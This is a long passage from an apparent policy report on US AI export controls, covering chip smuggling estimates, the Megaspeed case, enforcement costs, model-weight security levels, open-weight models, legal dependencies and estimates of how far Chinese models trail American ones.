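The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who disclosed their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

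*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a higher estimate, putting the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power, and about 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a capped country by default. Comparing this estimate with the CNAS one does not show how fast smuggling grew, because CNAS counted chips in a single year and Epoch AI measured computing power over a longer period. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the low end of Epoch AI's range does not depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

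Some signs of diversion can be found cheaply by comparing trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Proving who moved the servers costs more because it takes agents, foreign police and prosecutors. The largest case Kessler mentioned is an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

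These figures are a fairly strong reason to fund the first lever properly before adding another. For illustration, if the extra $179 million for enforcement kept 50,000 H100-equivalents a year out of China, it would cost about $3,600 per chip, a small fraction of the chip's price.

### Megaspeed and the letter nobody sent

More funding would not have solved every problem in the Megaspeed case. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents checked its sites alongside Singapore police, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).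 The Justice Department then took the lead and had announced no charges by December 1, 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

BIS could have acted much more quickly by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List or sending Nvidia an is-informed letter, either of which would have required a license for further sales. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, BIS had done neither when Nvidia voluntarily blocked Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, though Commerce says it followed proper procedure. If Trump is right, the obstacle was diplomatic, and doubling the number of agents would not have removed it.

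Cooperation with Singapore may also have fallen short. Its government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). When a control depends on foreign police, officials in Washington have to answer their questions, and it is easy to leave the cost of that work out of a budget.

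Congress is now trying to find out what happened. House Democrats asked Lutnick in November whether anyone had halted or transferred the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for a list of every is-informed letter since January 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that his committee has authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear on December 17. The answers could show whether BIS lacked staff, was protecting a criminal case or was under political pressure.

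Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same committee on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centers, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Governments often ask sellers to check their buyers because it costs the state little, but the Megaspeed case shows that these checks are limited when the buyer refuses.

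### What companies and their customers pay

According to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. The statement does not include the cost of these changes. The salaries are trivial for a company of Nvidia's size, but a small reseller that must screen the same buyers has far fewer sales to spread the cost over.

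Exporters are also getting less help. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), BIS is focusing on enforcement and engaging less with industry, which adds to the compliance burden. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Sheppard Mullin notes that the 2027 request does not mention the license backlog, and cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Exporters can now need a lawyer for questions that an official might once have answered by phone.

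Waiting for a license can cost a company more than the paperwork does. If a data center operator borrowed $1 billion at 8 percent interest and waited three months for a license, it would pay about $20 million in interest on money it couldn't yet use. The November 2026 rule creates more situations where companies could face such waits. According to Morrison Foerster, it also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

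Companies have to plan around what officials say as well as what the rules require. According to EconoTimes, Trump said on November 20 that the administration was not allowing data centers to go to other countries. He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. An operator in Norway could reasonably put off an order until it knew what Trump's statement meant.

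Enforcement also burdens foreign governments, which can respond in ways that weaken the controls. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that even close US allies were calling for AI computing power from non-American suppliers. Critics of the Diffusion Rule had predicted this reaction.

### The price of guarding weights

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for running finished models that meets RAND's highest security level, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The paper says developers could build it today with proven technology. The design splits the system into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most sensitive components do exactly what they should.

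RAND's summary gives no construction cost, but the restrictions on how the building operates may cost more than its construction. It has limited connections to the outside world, its software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security work, emergency services and pilot projects, not for general use. In a hypothetical example, if such restrictions cut the useful output of a site with 100,000 chips by 5 percent, the operator would lose the work of 5,000 chips, or $150 million of hardware at an assumed $30,000 each.

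A draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is less demanding and broader in scope. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft, SP 800-239, covers access, management, computation and storage in AI data centers. It is voluntary, but earlier NIST standards have been written into federal contracts, so a company that wants government customers may eventually have to follow it. Although the draft describes security as a responsibility shared with tenants and model owners, data center operators would carry out most of the measures.

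Wiley's account mentions no cost estimate for the draft either. Any estimate based on the draft would be too low for a full weights control, because NIST leaves the site perimeter, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel to a related project. The company that owns the building would pay most of the cost of guarding weights, but nobody can yet compare that cost with the cost of policing chips.

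### Eighteen days without two models

The June 2026 letter that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models cost the government almost nothing to issue, but everyone lost access for up to 18 days. There seems to be no public estimate of the lost sales or of the cost to customers who had built products on the models.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why the usual methods of enforcement did not work. An official can check a shipment of chips by serial number and visit the warehouse, but a customer of an online model gives an email address and fills in a form that doesn't ask for nationality. Software can disguise the customer's location, and an American can pass answers on to a foreigner. The think tank concludes that export controls work only where there is something physical to check.

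Given months instead of 90 minutes, a company could ask its users for passports, and many would comply. But with 10 million users and a cost of $2 per check (both figures are invented), the bill would be $20 million. If the system wrongly rejected 1 percent of users, 100,000 people would lose access. The checks still wouldn't stop anyone from forwarding an answer.

R Street also expects the episode to push other countries to develop their own AI systems. Nobody can measure that effect yet, but the worry is reasonable, and the effect could last years longer than the 18 days.

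| Lever | The state pays for | Companies pay for | Everyone else bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Agents, licensing staff, officials abroad | Customer checks, delay, lost sales | Less access abroad, friction with allies and China |
| Weights | Standards and audits | Secure buildings, less flexible operations | Slower or more limited services |
| Access to models | Very little at first | Identity checks or withdrawn products | Sudden loss of access |
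| People | License reviews and background checks | Vetting and a smaller choice of recruits | Fewer opportunities for foreign researchers |

The main drawback of limits on personnel is probably that they drive talent away from the country, a loss that no enforcement budget includes.

### When a new lever can reuse old checks

Adding a lever costs little when it relies on information that someone already has to collect. Under the November rule, overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and several other countries must identify their end users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a know-your-customer scheme, or something like it, just to enforce its existing rules. Once an operator has recorded who a customer is and who owns it, checking that customer against a rule on distillation costs little more.

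NIST's draft offers a similar saving. It calls for data centers to try to detect distillation, partly by monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. An operator that does this for its own security also collects evidence that could help enforce a limit on access.

Auditing chips and model weights together would save some money, but the two audits require different skills. One visit to a data center could cover both the chip count and the security of the weights, so the government would pay only once for travel and for negotiating access with the host country. But an inspector who can match serial numbers to invoices may be unable to judge whether an encryption system works. Accredited private assessors could check the security at the operator's expense, as BIS intended under the Diffusion Rule, though BIS would still need someone qualified to recognize a bad report.

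The levers would compete first for those specialists. BIS asked for 38 more engineers and technical experts to make the assessments behind licensing decisions and enforcement cases. Sheppard Mullin says they would also testify in criminal trials. A control on model weights would need similar people to decide which models it covers. If one of them spent three weeks preparing for a smuggling trial, their work on chip licenses and model weights would be delayed.

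BIS also runs tariff investigations into goods from timber to drones and enforces a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in cars. Enforcing a new AI lever would therefore compete with that work as well as with chip controls.

### One budget, three levers

A small example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. An agency has 100 officials. Each lever takes 20 of them just to write rules, process licenses and keep up with the technology, and the rest look for violations. If n officials look for violations of one lever, they stop n/(n + 20) of the attempts to get past it, so each extra official helps less than the one before. A rival has to get past every lever, and the levers fail independently.

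With one lever, 80 officials look for violations and stop 80 percent of attempts. With two, each lever gets 30 officials and stops 60 percent. With three, each gets about 13 and stops 40 percent. The last column assumes that the second and third levers reuse existing checks, so each takes only 5 officials to run.

| Levers | Each lever stops | Rival gets past all | Rival gets past all, if new levers reuse checks |
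|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 10% |

Without reuse, the second lever helps slightly and the third makes the regime worse than chip controls alone. With reuse, the third lever still helps. A bigger budget makes the third lever helpful even without reuse. With 200 officials, the rival gets past a one-lever regime 10 percent of the time, a two-lever regime 4 percent and a three-lever regime 2.7 percent. The increase BIS has requested, which would more than double its enforcement positions, could therefore change how many levers are worth running.

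The answer is different if the levers guard three separate routes and a rival needs only one of them. The rival then always succeeds against one or two levers, because at least one route is unguarded. Against three levers without reuse, a rival with a single attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time. Three thinly staffed controls on separate routes are therefore still poor protection, but better than one excellent control.

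### Could chips report on themselves?

Hardware verification would provide evidence of a chip's location, or eventually of its activity, without an inspector's visit. Egan recommends "technology-forward solutions" alongside stronger enforcement, and one Senate bill would ask Commerce to track AI chips. Nvidia has already deployed its Fleet Intelligence system to help detect smuggling. Verification could save a lot of inspection work. BIS has 25 officials abroad, and if each could inspect one site a week, a site might wait a year for its second inspection, whereas a chip could report its location every day.

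The first objection is that automatic reports still create work. If a million chips report and one in a thousand sends a false alarm each month, that makes 1,000 alarms a month, or 40 for each official abroad. Officials could ignore single faults and investigate only when hundreds of chips at one site stop reporting at the same time, but smugglers would learn to move chips in smaller batches.

Tracking also works only if the owner cannot switch it off. Megaspeed's reluctance to let Nvidia examine some of its chips suggests that a voluntary system would be weakest at the sites where it is most needed. A compulsory system would raise the price of the chips and make foreign buyers worry about what the US government could see. This is presumably why Egan also recommends technical ways to protect partners' privacy. New tracking features also won't locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that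 smugglers have already delivered, unless the chips' owners install them.

Finally, a location report doesn't identify the user. A chip that stays in Malaysia but is rented to someone in Shenzhen would pass every location check. Meters that record what a chip computes could help, but they are years away.

Hardware verification would also weaken the case for a second lever. In the example with 100 officials, suppose it let each official who looks for chip violations do the work of two. A rival would then get past chip controls alone 11 percent of the time instead of 20, and past two levers on the same route 10 percent of the time instead of 16. The second lever's advantage would shrink from 4 percentage points to about 1.

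## Single points of failure in current AI controls

Several US levers for restricting AI depend on the same statute, suppliers or technology, and would weaken together if one of those failed. No single failure would end every restriction. The table lists the five most important points of failure.

| If this fails | Levers it weakens | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer's security | Limits on training chips, weight exports and model access | Limits on chips for running models |
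| The lead of closed models over open ones | Weight security, access limits and vetting, for any capability that open models match | Protection of newer models; limits on chips |
| Legal authority, or the will to use it | Chip licenses, the remote access rule, letters about models | Companies' own security; allies' own controls |
| A few suppliers and allied governments | Chip licenses and every condition attached to them | Weight security |
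| Encryption or hardware attestation | Weight security and chip tracking | Physical inspection; isolated systems |

### Stolen weights

RAND's 2024 report based the five security levels described earlier on 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and break-ins. RAND asked experts how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes.

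| Level | What it should usually withstand | How the developer keeps the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Inside the company | None specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on staff laptops | None specified |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | 2 |
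| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | In isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | On a network with no outside connection, except copies in use | 8 |

RAND treats different kinds of attack as separate routes to the model weights, so better network security doesn't make up for poor control of visitors. A thief can succeed by stealing a single extra copy from a less secure machine.

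*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from early December that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed the description because RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but in its own August risk report, Anthropic had put sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using newly discovered flaws, "out of scope" for its safeguards, and had said that no leading developer met that standard.

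Anthropic had already narrowed its commitment to protect against insiders. Its level 3 standard, which is separate from RAND's, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders who are sophisticated or working under a state's influence.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A more recent incident involved access to models rather than their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route had been open for several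 weeks. State hackers are harder to notice, and RAND warns that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

The number of developers also matters, because a rival needs only one good model. Suppose five companies have comparable models and each has a 5 percent chance a year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 23 percent. If four of them cut their risk to 1 percent and the fifth does nothing, the chance is still about 9 percent, and more than half of it comes from the fifth company.

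Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that the companies would need to isolate their systems, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors, which is a good argument for requiring them of every company. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require more of the laboratories. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat their security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

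AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Experienced staff should help, but RAND's security level 4 also requires changes to hardware and possibly to how data centers are set up. RAND's 2026 design for a level 5 data center would protect finished models while they run, but a thief could instead steal weights from the machines that train models or the ones researchers use.

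### Open models that catch up

Once anyone publishes a model that matches a closed one, controls on the closed model's weights and users no longer keep its capabilities from people with enough chips to run the published model. Restrictions on distilling the closed model also lose most of their purpose.

In July, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies AI risks, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The estimate may not include the summer's strongest open model, Kimi K3, because Moonshot published its weights at the end of that month.

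Hedlin describes the gap between open and closed models as narrowing. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, thinks it is probably widening, though danielms works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in playing down their risks. Hedlin compares open models with the closed models that customers can use, while danielms compares them with the models that laboratories keep for internal work. Both could be right if laboratories are holding back their best systems for longer.

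The lag between closed and open models sets a rough limit on how long a weight control is useful. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, and open models catch up four to seven months after that, the control protects the model's hacking capabilities for seven to ten months. That could be enough time to fix the most serious software flaws the model can find, but it is too short for a government that wants to keep those capabilities from other countries permanently. The control will therefore almost certainly fail for any given capability, and the main uncertainty is when.

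The June 2026 letter to Anthropic may have run into this problem. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the letter's withdrawal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, so nobody outside the government can say how much the alternatives mattered.

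In the September Lawfare essay *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish model weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Limiting the supply of chips is the most obvious candidate, but it works much better against large users than small ones. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of about 20 H200s. A Chinese company that rented those chips abroad would use less than 3 percent of the computing power that triggers the November remote access rule. Chip controls could prevent the company from running thousands of copies of K3, but one copy may be enough for a hacker.

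Washington could also require a license before an American company publishes a powerful model, but most of the capable open models are Chinese. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could deprive Chinese developers of customers and suppliers and might discourage future releases, but they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

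The US government therefore depends partly on the Chinese government, which has not decided how open its developers may be. It can reduce that dependence by preparing for the capability to spread. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools reach many users. This makes sense for hacking, where the same model can help find a flaw and fix it, but it helps much less if the government's aim is to stay ahead of China.

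### One statute and one small agency

The Commerce Department controls dual-use exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security judged the act the most likely basis for the June order as well, and notes that Commerce regularly uses it to send is-informed letters about chips and chipmaking equipment. Chip licenses, the remote-access rule and any future letter about a model therefore all depend largely on one law. BIS, still a small agency, administers all of them, and the president can tell the department to tighten or drop any of them.

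Policy reversal is the most likely of the five failures because it has happened repeatedly. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, eased restrictions on the H20, relaxed its review of H200-class chips and withdrew the letter to Anthropic. Each decision affected one control or rule, but a trade agreement with China could affect several at once, since the same officials could offer chip licenses, Entity List removals and looser rules on rented computing power in one bargain.

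Government discretion makes restrictions easy to reverse, but it also makes new ones hard to predict. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over leading models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for a letter that may arrive without warning and lapse two weeks later.

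A court ruling would probably do narrower damage. If a judge held that using a model remotely is not an export, Commerce would lose its basis for letters like the one in June, but chips would remain controlled because they are physical goods. The remote access rule would probably survive for the same reason. A license requirement for weights faces a separate risk, which is that courts could treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unclear and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system from the start.

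A ruling on the limits of the statute itself could have broader effects. If a court decided that BIS may control where a chip goes but may not set conditions on what customers compute with it, the physical chip controls would stand, but the agency could lose both the limits on rented computing power and the conditions on H200 sales at once.

Congress could reduce the dependence on presidential discretion by writing the most important chip restrictions into law, so that a president would need Congress to repeal them. But Congress would also have to act whenever a threshold became outdated, as the 10^26 limit on training operations did in less than two years. A reasonable compromise would be to put the basic prohibition in the statute and let BIS adjust the thresholds within set limits. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over one lever, but BIS would still enforce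 it and the president could still decide how vigorously.

Controls with a different legal basis would do more to reduce dependence on export licensing. A security standard in government contracts with AI companies would work without it, as would a company's own protection of its model weights. Chip controls adopted by allied governments could survive a change in US policy.

### A few suppliers and their governments

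FDD (2025) argues that effective controls focus on chokepoints, including chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and know-how about models. The chip chokepoint consists mainly of three companies, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. This concentration lets the United States influence data centers and cloud companies in countries where it has no police powers.

One good alternative supplier would weaken almost every condition that Washington attaches to chips, as it would have under the Diffusion Rule. This failure looks likely to be gradual, because Huawei's chips still trail the best foreign ones and the company would need to make enough of them to supply foreign buyers as well as Chinese ones. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the main way to slow Huawei down. Just Security argues that controls on advanced equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, although export controls can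 no longer determine which country leads in AI.

An allied government could also stop cooperating. Controls on chipmaking equipment would withstand this better than controls on finished chips. A Chinese factory needs lithography machines from the Netherlands and other tools from the United States, so losing Dutch cooperation would remove one barrier but leave others in place. Smugglers of finished chips, however, can use whichever country checks shipments least carefully.

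U.S. policy can make this failure more or less likely. Tech Policy Press warns that allies who find that policy protectionist or unpredictable may start developing their own sources of AI. R Street's *Model Panic* similarly argues that the June shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. Both are critics of broad export controls, but a government that has seen two American models become unavailable overnight has a reason to pay for an alternative, even a slightly worse one.

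A war or earthquake in Taiwan would be a different kind of failure, because it would cut off chip supplies to American buyers along with everyone else and make China's own factories more valuable by comparison. FDD wants the United States to use the time gained from controls to expand allied supply, which would make such a disaster less damaging. But if more countries produced chips, the controls would depend on more governments' cooperation. The safest places for new factories are therefore countries that already enforce similar controls.

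### Encryption and hardware attestation

Encryption protects stored weights, employees' logins and the links between data centers. Hardware attestation uses similar mathematics to verify facts about a chip, such as its identity or the software it is running. The chip signs a message containing these facts with a secret key, and an outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature without visiting the data center.

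Confidential computing keeps a model encrypted while a chip runs it, and releases the decryption key only after the chip has attested, with a cryptographic signature, that its software is safe. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next major step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use. A chip registry or location check could use the same signatures. If someone found a way to forge them, both the chip control and the weight control could fail at once. An operator could report that a chip in Shenzhen was in Singapore, and a thief could make an unsafe machine look safe and receive the key to a model.

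In early December 2026, US officials revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, according to Mehta. Nobody has reported any effect on model weights or chip verification, but the case illustrates a common dependency, because unrelated organizations often rely on the same few encryption methods. Faisal reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called recent discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organizations to adopt post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

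The agency also says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This is a smaller danger for model weights than for military secrets. If a thief copied an encrypted model in 2026 and could not decrypt it until 2029, open models would probably have overtaken it long before then.

Today's chip controls rely on licenses, customer records and site visits, so dependence on attestation is still mostly a future problem. Designers can limit that dependence before governments make attestation mandatory. They can make the signing method replaceable, so that a mathematical discovery doesn't leave millions of chips with signatures nobody can trust. They can also avoid using one manufacturer's master key for both chip tracking and weight protection. Inspectors should still visit a sample of sites and compare the chips' serial numbers with the reports, because a visit can reveal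 a missing chip even if someone has forged its signature.

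## Working out which lever slowed progress

How much a government loses when a lever fails depends on how much that lever was slowing China's progress, and nobody has measured this directly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls, maturing chip stacks and a crackdown on distillation together. An official deciding which control to strengthen would want to know how many of those months each factor accounts for.

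### No second China to compare

US chip controls have applied to every Chinese AI laboratory since 2022, and no other country resembles China closely enough to show how those laboratories would have progressed without them. France faces no such controls, but on Epoch AI's index of model capability, the French company Mistral's Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, against 139 for a model Alibaba had released in late April. Alibaba's higher score more likely reflects the far greater number of people and amount of money China puts into AI than any benefit from chip controls.

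The timing of a change in progress doesn't show which lever caused it either, because governments and companies often change several at once, as the US government did in October 2022. In 2026 Washington relaxed its review of H200-class chips, American companies acted against distillation, and BIS then restricted rented computing power. Any of these could explain a change in Chinese models in early 2027.

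Stockpiles make the dates even less useful. Suppose a laboratory buys two years' worth of chips just before a chip rule takes effect, and 18 months later the government adds a control on weights. The laboratory runs short of chips and slows down six months after the second control, so anyone going by the dates would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the control on weights.

A published model reveals little about the compute used to develop it. A model with 30 billion active weights takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and four times as many to train on 60 trillion, but the file is the same size either way. The file also contains no record of failed experiments. Epoch AI lists the training compute of most leading US models from 2025 as unknown.

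### Dividing a joint effect

Even with perfect data, there might be no single answer. In the earlier example with fixed proportions, output falls by 0.75 under the chip control alone, by 0.36 under the know-how control alone and by 0.75 under both.

If the chip control comes first, it gets credit for the entire 0.75 and the know-how control for nothing. If the know-how control comes first, it gets 0.36, which leaves 0.39 for the chip control. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages a lever's contribution over every possible order:

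chip control: (0.75 + 0.39) / 2 = 0.57

know-how control: (0 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.18

The size of the disagreement depends on how the inputs combine. Every row of the table uses the same two controls. The last row treats them as restricting separate routes, one training and the other theft, and a rival needs only one of these routes.

| How the inputs combine | Chip control: first, second | Know-how or theft control: first, second | Shapley values |
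|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0.75, 0.39 | 0.36, 0 | 0.57 and 0.18 |
| Square root of the product | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.15 |
| Simple average | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.375 and 0.18 |
| Separate routes | 0, 0.36 | 0, 0.36 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

Only the simple average assigns each control a loss that doesn't depend on the order in which the controls are counted. When the controls block separate routes, whichever is counted second is credited with the entire loss, although neither works without the other.

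The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit. The shares add up to the total, two levers that contribute equally get equal shares, and a lever that never makes a difference gets zero. But it doesn't predict what happens if a government drops a lever. With fixed proportions, dropping the know-how control doesn't reduce the slowdown as long as the chip control holds, even though the know-how control's Shapley value is 0.18. Dropping the chip control reduces the slowdown by 0.39, which is less than its Shapley value of 0.57. An official deciding which control to drop needs these reductions and can ignore the Shapley values.

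The average also depends on how officials count levers. Suppose the chip regime consists of a ban on selling chips and a ban on selling the machines that make them, and that neither works alone because China can switch to the other source. Counting the bans as two levers instead of one raises the know-how control's share from 0.18 to 0.24, although nothing about the controls or China has changed.

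### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, reached a similar figure by a similar method. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is

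p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models using 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 solved it half the time. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

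DeepSeek's own test results make V4 look about as good as American models released two months before it, but its technical paper estimates that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted by CFR, the New York foreign policy think tank. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they can see, so the private results deserve more weight. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores.

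Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its front-end coding results. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, showed how much this depends on the index:

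| Estimate | Model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI average since 2023 | Best Chinese model at the time | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's method | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. Epoch AI's method adjusts for each test's difficulty. The longer figure is probably more accurate for general ability, and K3 did badly elsewhere. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest leading models at hacking.

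China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This is a difference in scores, and converting it into months of lag requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a steady seven-month lag came to equal nearly twice as many points. The lag also measures how long ago American models were as good as China's are now, not how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American ones. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release.

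American release decisions also affect the measured gap. If laboratories hold back their best models, or the government asks them to, the gap between published models shrinks without any progress in China. Restrictions on releasing models could therefore make chip controls look less effective than they are.

### The gap in total computing power

The United States and China differ much more in compute than in capability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records and Chinese production, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

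China cannot soon close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Two writers at ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total AI computing capacity. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second writer admitted to guessing a lot and said both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

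Rented capacity is the least certain part of any such total. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies don't publish the figure, and it identifies none that gave it to the US government.

### What the shortage of compute can explain

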